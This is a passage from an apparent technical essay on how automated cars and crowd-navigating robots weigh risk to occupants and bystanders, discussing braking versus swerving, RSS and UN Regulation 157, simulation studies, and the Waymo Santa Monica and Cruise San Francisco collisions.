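*Considering Perspectives* criticises the Munich planner for treating risk as the same from everyone's point of view. This is partly unfair, because the Munich harm model gives the pedestrian and the car in a collision very different changes in speed, 9.5 and 0.5 m/s. But it does not estimate how uncertain other people are about the car's next move. For example, a driver with the car in her blind spot cannot prepare for it, however well the car's sensors detect her.

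The 2026 paper tests the difference in 683 CommonRoad scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving. The planner minimised risk from the car's own perspective, from other road users' perspectives or from an equal mixture of both. Compared with using only the car's perspective, the mixture lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Using only other road users' perspectives gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

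When the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict the car's behaviour well, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles. When they assumed more uncertainty, it slowed down and merged behind both. Slowing down is closer to what a proportionality limit should encourage, since it reduces the danger to people who have no warning. But the researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand, and as in the Munich simulations, the other vehicles did not react to the car. The percentages also describe ordinary manoeuvres, so they do not show how to trade risk to occupants against risk to bystanders in an emergency.

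*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead judges a trajectory by how well it fits the reasons of the people it affects, including road users, policymakers and the wider public. This could expose a trajectory that scores well under a planner's cost function but that hardly anyone would accept. Someone must still decide what happens when the cyclist's reasons conflict with the passenger's.

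Geisslinger did not test the risk functions on a vehicle in his thesis, but he planned to put them on EDGAR, the university's research vehicle, a converted Volkswagen T7 with a safety driver. The prototype would first have to become much faster. On one core of a laptop processor, it needed about 2.7 milliseconds for each candidate trajectory, more than half of that for the risk and responsibility calculations. Predicting the movements of five road users took roughly another 107 milliseconds. A hundred candidates would therefore take almost 0.4 seconds, four times the planner's intended update interval. Most of this work can run in parallel, and Geisslinger expects faster code to solve the problem. Until then, an engineer could meet the deadline by sampling fewer trajectories, but the planner might miss a mild swerve that would have avoided the need for a violent one.

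## Braking, swerving and pulling over in an emergency

A planner that accounts for everyone's risk needs reliable predictions and enough time to use them. When a car has neither, engineers nearly always want it to brake. Their good reasons for this weaken as speed rises, and braking helps much less if the car starts late or gets a person's position wrong. Waymo and Cruise cars have each hit a pedestrian in circumstances where these limits on braking are relevant.

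### Why braking comes first

Braking keeps the car on the path other people expect it to take. A driver behind should have left room to stop, and a pedestrian on the verge is out of danger as long as the car stays in its lane. A swerve moves the danger into space other people use, usually without warning.

Braking helps even when the car can't stop in time, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car that slows from 50 to 25 km/h before it hits something has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy. But an incomplete swerve can be worse than not swerving, because the car may clip the obstacle at an angle and slide into the next lane.

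A car can't brake and steer at full strength at the same time. Its tyres have a limited amount of grip to share between the two:

a_b² + a_s² ≤ (μg)²

where a_b is the deceleration from braking, a_s the sideways acceleration from steering, μ the friction coefficient of the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A car that spends all its grip on steering enters the neighbouring lane at close to its original speed, and anyone there takes nearly the full force.

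Braking also requires less evidence of danger than swerving does. Suppose, using invented figures, that an object ahead is a real danger with probability *p*, and that either manoeuvre would then avert a risk of 0.3. Hard braking imposes a risk of 0.001 on people in the car behind, while swerving imposes a risk of 0.02 on a cyclist. Under a three-to-one rule, where the expected risk averted must be at least three times the risk imposed, the car may brake if *p* is at least 0.01 but may swerve only if *p* is at least 0.2. A plastic bag that looks faintly like a child can therefore justify braking but not swerving towards the cyclist.

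The case for swerving gets stronger with speed. A car travelling at speed *v* needs v²/(2a) metres to stop if it decelerates at *a*, but only about v·√(2w/a) metres to move sideways by *w* at the same acceleration. The figures in the table are for a sideways move of 2 metres and an acceleration of 8 m/s² for both braking and swerving. They leave out reaction time and the distance needed to straighten up afterwards.

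| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m |

The two distances are equal at about 41 km/h. On a street outside a school, braking is therefore usually both the mildest and the most effective option. On a faster road, a car that is only allowed to brake cannot make some evasive manoeuvres that a human driver might.

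### The rule against a second crash

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a set of formal rules for judging whether a car has driven safely and who is to blame for a crash. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

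Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time and then brakes gently, at b_min, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², the distance is about 23 metres.

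RSS requires a car to keep this distance so that, as long as the assumptions hold, it can brake in an emergency without having to swerve around the car in front. It also requires cars to drive carefully where something could hide another road user.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. This rule both requires evasive action and limits it. When it is too late to brake, the car must steer into the next lane if that lane is empty, but it has no duty to do so if it would hit a cyclist there.

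The rule is simple to explain, but it doesn't compare the crash a car avoids with the one it causes. It doesn't require a car to scrape a parked van to avoid running over a child, because scraping the van would be a second crash. The German and EU provisions on property clearly favour hitting the van.

Read literally, the rule would forbid even the partial swerve on the hypothetical bend, because the vehicle might hit the pedestrian. Like any ban on endangering bystanders, it needs a threshold in practice for how much risk is allowed, which makes it a risk cap.

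Similar wording appears in UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. A system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The original text also lays down how it may behave in an emergency:

- The system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as one.
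- It must brake as hard as necessary, up to the car's full braking performance.
- It may also steer around the danger "when appropriate", but the car may not cross the lane marking.
- It may not end the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off.

The ban on crossing the lane marking is a hard constraint, and an engineer can check it without estimating anyone's risk. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has about 0.8 metres on each side. It can edge away from a van that drifts over the line, but it can't get around a lorry that blocks the whole lane. The ban protects people in the next lane, but it also rules out swerving into that lane when it is empty.

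Regulation 157 treats a minimal risk manoeuvre separately from an emergency manoeuvre. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the original text has the car slow down in its lane, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². A car that pulls over or stops gently has time to check who is around it, but a car in an emergency manoeuvre may not.

### Simulating an escape past a lorry

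Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) studied a situation that steering within the lane cannot solve in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. A large lorry has pulled out at a suburban T-junction and blocks the road in front of an automated car, which can brake or try to get past.

The researchers describe the car's behaviour as a state machine, a diagram of the conditions the car can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

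1. The car drives normally.
2. It detects a hazard and evaluates the risk.
3. If the risk is high, it treats a collision as imminent. A smaller state machine then rates how severe and how likely the hazard is, how controllable the situation is and how well the car can manoeuvre, and chooses between avoiding the collision and softening it.
4. The car executes the manoeuvre and, if it succeeds, returns to normal driving.
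5. If the manoeuvre times out or fails, the car enters a state of failed mitigation.
6. It then carries out a post-incident response, such as alerting the emergency services.

Outcomes fall into seven loss levels, from least to most severe: customer dissatisfaction, damage to objects outside the car, failure of the mission, damage to the car, environmental harm, injury and death. Injury and death count as irreversible.

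Two features of this scale would worry anyone writing a proportionality limit. It ranks damage to the car above damage to other people's objects, although their owners did not choose the journey. It also has only one level for injuries, so an occupant's broken arm counts the same as a bystander's. The state machine has the same gap, because it has no separate transition for a car that gets past the lorry but knocks down a cyclist.

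For the tests, Arab and colleagues used a planner that grows a tree of possible movements from the car's current position. It uses some branches to search for a way through and others to search for a stop or a slower impact. The steering strategies were a dodge, which is a swerve without sliding, and a drift, which deliberately slides the car to gain sideways movement. As a last resort, the car could drift into the lorry to turn a head-on collision into a glancing one.

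The 1,880 simulations varied the car's speed, the road's friction and the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nothing changes). The main comparison uses 1,165 of them, all on a dry road with good grip at 30 to 72 km/h. Braking alone avoided the lorry in 45 per cent of these cases, and the steering strategies did so in 81 per cent. Mean residual impact speed was 18.9 km/h with braking, 9.3 km/h with the dodge and 9.0 km/h with the drift.

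In the map of outcomes, the car could avoid the crash without an aggressive manoeuvre in 44.5 per cent of cases. In another 36.1 per cent it could escape only by an aggressive manoeuvre, and in 18.2 per cent it could neither escape nor do much to soften the impact. Only 22 cases, or 1.9 per cent, lay in between. The necessity requirement therefore rules out an aggressive swerve in the first group, and a swerve would achieve little in the third. The question of proportionality arises mainly in the second group, where only an aggressive swerve would avoid the crash.

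The remaining crashes can be more severe even when the average impact speed is lower, because steering removes the easier cases and leaves those in which the car is fast and close. If the averages count an avoided crash as 0 km/h, which is unclear in the paper, the crashes that still happen average about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with the drift.

The paper also breaks success rates down by speed and by time to collision:

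| Condition | Cases | Braking alone | Dodge | Drift to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 km/h | 390 | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 41–56 km/h | 469 | 46% | 83% | 85% |
| 57–72 km/h | 306 | 18% | 46% | 48% |
| Up to 0.7 s left | 323 | 15% | 26% | 27% |
| 0.7–1.3 s left | 483 | 47% | 77% | 80% |
| Over 1.3 s left | 359 | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The manuscript, which had been submitted to a journal for review, gives inconsistent results by speed band and by time band. Both sets cover the same 1,165 cases, so they should give the same overall rates. Weighted by the number of cases, the speed bands give 45 per cent for braking and 78 to 80 per cent for the two steering strategies, close to the headline figures. The time bands give 50 per cent for braking and only 70 to 71 per cent for steering. Steering does better than braking in both sets, but the time bands would shrink its advantage from 36 points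 to about 20.

The simulations, as the paper describes them, put nobody in the escape path, which matters much more for proportionality. They varied the car's speed, the lorry's speed, the time to collision, the friction and the width of the gap, but included no pedestrian, cyclist or oncoming car. The paper's earlier hazard analysis mentions oncoming traffic and rear-end collisions, but the simulations did not vary these. The 81 per cent success rate therefore applies only to swerving into empty space.

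In eight runs that varied the width of the gap, the dodge and the drift to avoid always failed when the gap was narrow and always succeeded when it was wide. A person standing in a wide gap would narrow it, so both manoeuvres might fail there too. The car would then have to stop short of her, hit the lorry or hit her.

A designer could limit the risk a car may impose in such cases. Suppose that hitting the lorry carries a risk of 0.2 for the occupant and that the swerve would certainly prevent it. Under a three-to-one rule, the swerve may impose a risk of at most 0.067. If a pedestrian would suffer a harm of 0.8, the car may swerve only if its chance of hitting somebody is below about 8 per cent. A good sensor can easily establish this when the view is clear, but not when the lorry hides most of the gap.

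The simulations also assumed that the car detects and locates everything correctly. Even so, with one second left, no manoeuvre avoided the lorry at any speed once friction fell below 0.3, roughly the level of packed snow or ice.

### Four ways to get an evasive manoeuvre wrong

Arab and colleagues use a standard method of hazard analysis to list four unsafe control actions: the car fails to evade when it should, evades when it doesn't need to, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops evading too early or too late. They wrote the list for the lorry at the junction, but it also fits events on real roads.

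An autonomous car can fail to evade a danger that doesn't involve a collision. A Waymo carrying Sherman Watson stayed still for about ten minutes while two men smashed its windows. A state machine triggered only by obstacles would have classed the scene as safe because no collision was coming.

When autonomous cars take evasive action needlessly, they usually brake. In August 2024, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles over unexpected hard braking. US regulators had been investigating reports of cars that braked sharply and were then hit from behind.

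Sudden braking can also hurt the people aboard. An unbelted passenger keeps moving while the car slows around him. If the car decelerates at 8 m/s² and the seat in front is 0.6 metres away, he hits it at about 3 m/s, or 11 km/h, unless he can brace himself. A human driver tenses because she knows she is about to brake, but a robotaxi passenger looking at his phone has no such warning, and neither does a test driver whose hands are resting near the wheel.

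Harm to passengers from hard braking is easy to justify when the car brakes for a child, but braking for a plastic bag protects no one. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the car wait for better evidence before it brakes, but then it will also brake later for a child. A limit on harm to passengers therefore affects pedestrians too, even if the software contains no term comparing the two groups.

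### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8.30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was heading north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, passed between it and a large SUV in front, and crossed quickly into the Waymo's path.

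The car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

The reported impact speed comes from Waymo. According to the company's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal crash report, lists 6 mph, but Waymo supplied that report too. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed.

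Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver's would have had. The estimate comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed model, which the post does not name. It is probably NIEON, which models an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's software in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10, although NIEON represents a constantly attentive driver, which Scanlon and colleagues say does not exist.

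In the model, the human driver behaves as the automated car did until the conflict begins, including driving at the same speed. The model can therefore show whether a human would have braked sooner at 17 mph, but not whether a careful human would have been driving that fast past a queue of cars outside a school.

Simple arithmetic suggests that approaching 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision, whereas the Waymo's faster reaction only made it milder. If the simulated human and the Waymo both brake at 8 m/s², the human needs to start only about a quarter of a second later to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. Braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, in this case 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a Waymo approaching at 15 mph with the same reactions would have stopped before reaching the point of impact. The girl might also have been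 further across by then.

The car's speed of 17 mph was lawful where the girl crossed, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. But she crossed about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, which the car had left only a couple of seconds before, so the legal limit doesn't settle whether the car was going too fast.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has focused on this earlier period. On 28 January 2026, it opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes the time of day, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The investigation also covers the car's compliance with speed limits in and around school zones and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in early September 2026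 and had not determined a probable cause.

None of the four unsafe control actions captures this problem well. According to Waymo, the car needed to evade, did so promptly and kept braking until it stopped. The list covers only what happens after a hazard appears, when the approach speed has already determined which outcomes are possible. The RSS rule about hidden road users comes closer, since a tall SUV in a queue outside a school could obviously hide a child.

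In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with the Delft University of Technology. It simulates a careful driver who updates her beliefs as a situation develops and chooses between braking, swerving and a combination of the two. It can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Running ReD on the Santa Monica street, starting well before the girl appeared, would be a much fairer test than the 14 mph figure. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could try this if they had the car's data.

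### San Francisco, October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi with no passengers caused much worse injuries at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) later filed two reports it had commissioned with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one, partly redacted, by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

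| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crossing against the signal. The car is doing 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. It is doing 13.5 mph and still accelerating. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic stops her in the next lane. |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph. |
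| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. |

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for half a minute. Its software predicted her path and the Nissan's and compared each with the car's own planned path. It did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other, although the predictions were consistent with that almost two seconds before it happened. After the Nissan hit her, the car stopped tracking her and then recognised her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something occupied the road ahead.

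The car braked too late. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking by 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It requested braking half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman points out that the industry advertises superhuman reactions, and that a pedestrian stranded in traffic was itself a warning. Reacting to her landing with no delay is a lot to ask of a car, but it is reasonable to expect one to slow down when a person is stuck in the next lane, which requires no special reflexes.

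The second movement is harder to excuse. After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop in place or pulled over to the outermost lane, depending on where it located the impact. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view near the bumper, and the software's track of the woman's position was inaccurate. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so it selected the pull-over.

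The wrong collision type alone would not necessarily have made the car move, because the car was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software judged the spot unacceptable and drove on one-twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. If either the collision type or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car had other evidence of the woman's presence. Her lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. Her body also resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The resulting mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode and stopped it, but the system never recognised that anyone was there. Without the mismatch, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. A remote assistance team connected within about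 five seconds, but the car was already moving.

Cruise called the pull-over a way to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this industry term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A stationary car in a traffic lane may get hit, so moving it aside usually protects people. Here the manoeuvre did serious harm because the system had the person's position wrong.

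Suppose that pulling over averts a risk of 0.001 to other motorists, and that dragging somebody does a harm of 0.8. Under a three-to-one rule, the car may pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 2,400. The chance is far lower than that on an ordinary night, but far higher just after the car has hit something in a spot where it recently lost track of a pedestrian. The car could have stayed still without locating her, as long as it detected that it had lost track of her.

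Waiting would also have done very little harm, since no one was aboard and traffic was already disrupted. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote human's approval before it moved again. Staying still, the policy that left Watson trapped in his Waymo, would have been right here. A rule based only on whether the car is moving would treat the two cases alike, even though staying still prolonged a danger to Watson and would have prolonged only an obstruction here.

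In about ten seconds, the Cruise car made three of the four mistakes that Arab and colleagues describe. It braked late, released the brakes too soon and then made an unnecessary manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157 requires a car to come to a standstill after a detectable collision. The Cruise car did stop, but only for an instant, which suggests that such a rule should also specify how long the car must stay stopped and who may release it.

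California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, a car might pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary, particularly if it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The updated software was meant to keep the car still in such cases.

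The fix still relies on the car recognising the circumstances. A more cautious version would keep the car still by default after any impact near a recently tracked pedestrian, until it has positive evidence that the space under and around it is clear. Staying still could also cause harm, since a car can come to rest on someone, as this one eventually did on the woman's leg. But firefighters can lift a stationary car, and they have a much better view of who is underneath it.

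## Robots moving through dense crowds

A car can usually spare bystanders by braking in its lane. A delivery robot in a crowded station has no equally safe default, because people close behind may walk into it or trip over it if it stops. The robot is slower and lighter than a car, so each contact does less harm, but it may pass close to hundreds of people on a single trip.

### The freezing robot problem

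Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes erratic movements that can themselves be dangerous.

Part of the cause is that predictions spread out over time. Suppose a planner knows a woman's position to within a standard deviation of 0.1 m and her velocity to within 0.4 m/s. If her velocity stays constant, the standard deviation of her predicted position after *t* seconds is

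σ(t) = √(0.1² + (0.4t)²)

After one second, the circle that contains a pedestrian with 95 per cent probability has a radius of 1 metre. After three seconds the radius is almost 3 metres, and the circle would block most corridors. A planner that keeps the robot out of ten such circles soon has no path left.

Better prediction helps in a sparse crowd, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If four friends walk abreast down a corridor, a planner that treats their predicted paths as fixed will find no gap, even though the friends would readily step apart for someone coming the other way. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot took such extreme action to avoid people that it hit a wall.

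### Planning on other people's cooperation

Trautman's solution predicts the movements of the robot and the people together. It uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth curves, to model walking paths.

1. The program predicts a range of paths for the robot and for each person, based on their recent positions and likely destinations.
2. It lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close together.
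3. It selects a probable combination, and the robot starts along its own path in it. The program then plans again, about ten times a second.

The predictions therefore include people stepping aside as the robot approaches.

Trautman tested a cooperative planner in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres at no more than 0.3 m/s. He monitored the runs himself and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or object and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. He counted these runs as unsafe, even though he stopped the robot before any impact. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63 per cent), and the cooperative planner in 21 of 108 (19 per cent).

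The overall figures overstate the cooperative planner's safety, because fewer of its runs took place in dense crowds. If both planners had faced the same mix of densities, Trautman's counts imply that its unsafe rate would have been about 32 per cent, still half the other planner's rate. But above 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planner was unsafe in all five of its runs and the other planner in 15 of 16.

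Cooperation also moves some of the work of avoiding a collision onto people who never agreed to do it. Most can easily step aside, but a blind man may not know that the robot is coming, and a woman with a pram may have no room. Some people also block machines on purpose, as they have done to robotaxis carrying passengers. A robot can reasonably plan on people making room as long as it can still stop when they don't.

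### Simulated crowds and a real museum

In simulation, robots running recent navigation programs still often collide with people. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, ran a wheeled service robot through 30,000 trips in a simulated room 10 metres square. A collision with a person ended 4.5 per cent of trips with five pedestrians and 17.4 per cent of trips with ten. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of trips ran out of time, so the robot almost never froze.

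The training scores help explain both results. The program gained 50 points for reaching its goal. It lost 50 for hitting somebody and the same for running out of time, so it had little reason to wait. Malmir and colleagues think these incentives are the most plausible cause, and they consider the collision rate more important for deployment than the lack of freezing.

Their simulated pedestrians also contributed to the collisions, because they steer around a robot they have noticed but never slow down for it. In 78 per cent of the collisions with ten pedestrians, the person was approaching faster than the robot.

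*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) used pedestrians who never yield. With 30 pedestrians, its robot reached the goal in 88 per cent of trials and collided in 12 per cent. In the simulated factory of *EvoPlan* (2026), the robot kept about a metre from people and hit nobody when there were 10 pedestrians. With 50, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run, because every route entered someone's personal space and the robot moved closer to people to keep going.

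These rates show that collisions become more frequent as a crowd gets denser, even with programs designed for crowds. They can't be used to determine which program is safest, because they come from different rooms and different simulated people.

*HiCrowd* (2026) reports a more encouraging trial among real people, in which a robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times at up to 1 m/s, often with around ten people nearby, without significant collisions or freezing. However, a supervisor walked with the robot and held a handle that stopped it when released, and visitors may give more room to an accompanied robot. Twenty trips without a significant collision are also statistically compatible with a true rate of such collisions of up to about 14 per cent per trip.

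### Passive safety and the speed limit

Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually collide whatever it does. Ideally a robot would never enter such a state, but to guarantee this in a crowd it would have to know where everybody was about to go. Fraichard and other roboticists therefore also use a weaker guarantee called passive safety, under which the robot is at rest if a collision occurs. Someone may still walk into it, but the robot adds no energy to the impact.

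Passive safety leads directly to a speed limit. A robot moving at speed *v* covers *vτ* metres during its response delay *τ*, then another v²/(2a) metres while it brakes at *a*. Both distances must fit into the free space *d* ahead:

v²/(2a) + vτ ≤ d

Solving for *v* gives

v ≤ √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

The formula assumes that the space stays free until the robot stops. Someone walking towards the robot at speed *w* uses up w(τ + v/a) metres of that space before the robot stops. The speeds in the table are for braking at 1 m/s² with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

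| Free space | Limit if nobody approaches | Limit if someone approaches at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.82 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.81 m/s | 0.94 m/s |

With half a metre of space and someone approaching, the robot can barely move, so the guarantee can bring back the freezing problem. Braking harder raises the limit, but it could tip over a tall robot or throw a rider out of a powered wheelchair.

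### When stopping hurts people

Malmir and colleagues tested a simple override that stopped the robot whenever a collision seemed close. Stopping half a second before a predicted collision prevented between 6 and 15 per cent of collisions, depending on the size of the crowd. But stopping two seconds before raised the collision rate with ten pedestrians from 17.4 to 30.9 per cent, because people walked into the stationary robot.

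This is weak evidence against stopping in an ordinary corridor, where real people slow down for obstacles. Malmir and colleagues themselves think that a temporary stop is the safer way to fail among real people. But in an evacuation or a surge, people may be unable to stop because others are pushing from behind, and those at the back cannot see what is in the way. A robot that stops in a doorway could cause a pile-up.

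Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021), in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, warn that a robot's sudden stop endangers people walking behind it. They suggest that in some crowds, softly bumping into someone and pushing them along would be less dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a soft push imposes a risk of 0.002 on one person, while a sudden stop imposes a risk of 0.0005 on each of 20 people behind. The total risk from the stop is then 0.01, five times that from the push.

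Pushing someone still uses one person to spare others, and that person may be frail or have a small child in front of them. The necessity requirement therefore favours acting earlier. A robot could slow down gradually and leave the flow of people before it stops. When a fire alarm sounds, it could move away from the exits before a crowd reaches them.

Salvini and colleagues also describe a hypothetical airport accident. A humanoid robot carrying luggage loses its balance and starts to fall on a man in a semi-autonomous wheelchair. The wheelchair jerks forward and saves him, but it rolls over a frail elderly bystander's foot and seriously injures her. Whether the manoeuvre was proportionate depends on how badly the humanoid would have hurt the man. The wheelchair's software would also need to have checked for feet in its path, but Salvini and colleagues point out that typical sensor arrangements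 leave large blind areas close to such a machine.

### How individual risk caps add up

A risk cap that seems strict for one person can be lax for a crowd. Suppose a robot may take a 1 per cent chance of hitting any one person, and there are 50 people around it. If the chances are independent, the chance that it hits at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The chance of hitting someone depends on the independence assumption. If a single fault would make the robot hit all 50 people, and it would otherwise hit nobody, that chance is only 1 per cent. If the robot can hit at most one person, it is 50 per cent. But the expected number of people hit is 0.5 in all cases, so a limit on expected harm doesn't depend on the assumption. Averaging risk over everyone nearby, as the Munich planner does, would hide the problem because the average stays at 1 per cent however large the crowd is.

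A cap on the total risk alone could let one person bear all of it. A designer could combine it with a cap on the risk to each person, for example by allowing at most a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting any one person and at most 0.01 expected hits overall.

Trautman's cafeteria tests included a planner with an explicit cap on collision probability. It compared several speeds up to 0.3 m/s, discarded those with a collision probability above 0.3, and chose the fastest one left, or stopped the robot if there was none. This cap is firmer than the Munich planner's, but Trautman found the method inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. A 30 per cent chance of a collision may be tolerable at 0.3 m/s, where the harm is small, but would be reckless at 3 m/s, so a cap on probability alone cannot be set at one speed and applied at another.

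### The bend with a crowd on the verge

In the earlier hypothetical, a car comes round a bend and meets a lorry in its lane, with one pedestrian beside the car. Suppose there are now ten pedestrians, each facing the same risk as the one did before. The total risk to bystanders is ten times higher, while the occupant's risk stays the same.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to occupant | Risk to bystanders | Total | Averted ÷ imposed |
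|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | – |
| Partial swerve | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Full swerve | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

With one pedestrian, minimising the total, requiring a three-to-one ratio and banning any risk to bystanders each led to a different manoeuvre. With ten, all three rules select braking. The rules already agree once there are five people on the verge:

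| Pedestrians | Lowest total | Three-to-one ratio | No risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full swerve | Partial swerve | Braking |
| 2 to 4 | Partial swerve | Braking | Braking |
| 5 or more | Braking | Braking | Braking |

The choice of rule therefore matters most where few people are exposed, such as on a quiet road at night. Even a designer who cannot decide on the ratio can program a car to brake beside a crowded bus stop.

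A cap on each individual's risk is an exception. If the cap is 0.03 and the car otherwise protects its occupant as well as it can, it makes the partial swerve past ten people because each of them faces a risk of only 0.02, even though the swerve imposes a total risk of 0.20 to avert 0.09. The rules can also disagree in a crowd when a robot's sudden stop would endanger people behind it.

### Chance constraints and safety filters

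A chance constraint requires a planner to keep the probability of a collision below a chosen limit, δ. For a crowd, the limit should cover everyone together:

P(the robot hits anyone) ≤ δ

The probability of hitting anyone is at most the sum of the probabilities of hitting each person, even if the collisions are dependent. A planner can therefore satisfy the constraint by dividing δ among the people nearby. If δ is 1 per cent and there are 50 people, an equal split gives each a limit of 0.02 per cent.

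The planner then turns each limit into a safety distance. If its error in predicting a person's position along the line between the robot and the person follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a 1 per cent limit requires a margin of 0.70 m between the robot and the person's predicted position, after allowing for the size of both. A 0.02 per cent limit requires 1.06 m. The stricter limit adds only 36 cm, but at one person per square metre there isn't room even for the smaller margin.

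The bell-curve assumption is also doubtful in a crowd, where people turn round suddenly or run for a train. Conformal methods, which *CoCoNav* (2026) applies to crowd navigation, avoid this assumption by basing the margin on the size of past prediction errors. They usually assume instead that future errors will resemble past ones, which is unlikely if the data come from a normal afternoon and the crowd then panics. *CoCoNav* measures safety by the share of trips with at least one collision. This suits a joint chance constraint, but it counts a trip in which the robot hits five people the same as a trip in which it hits one.

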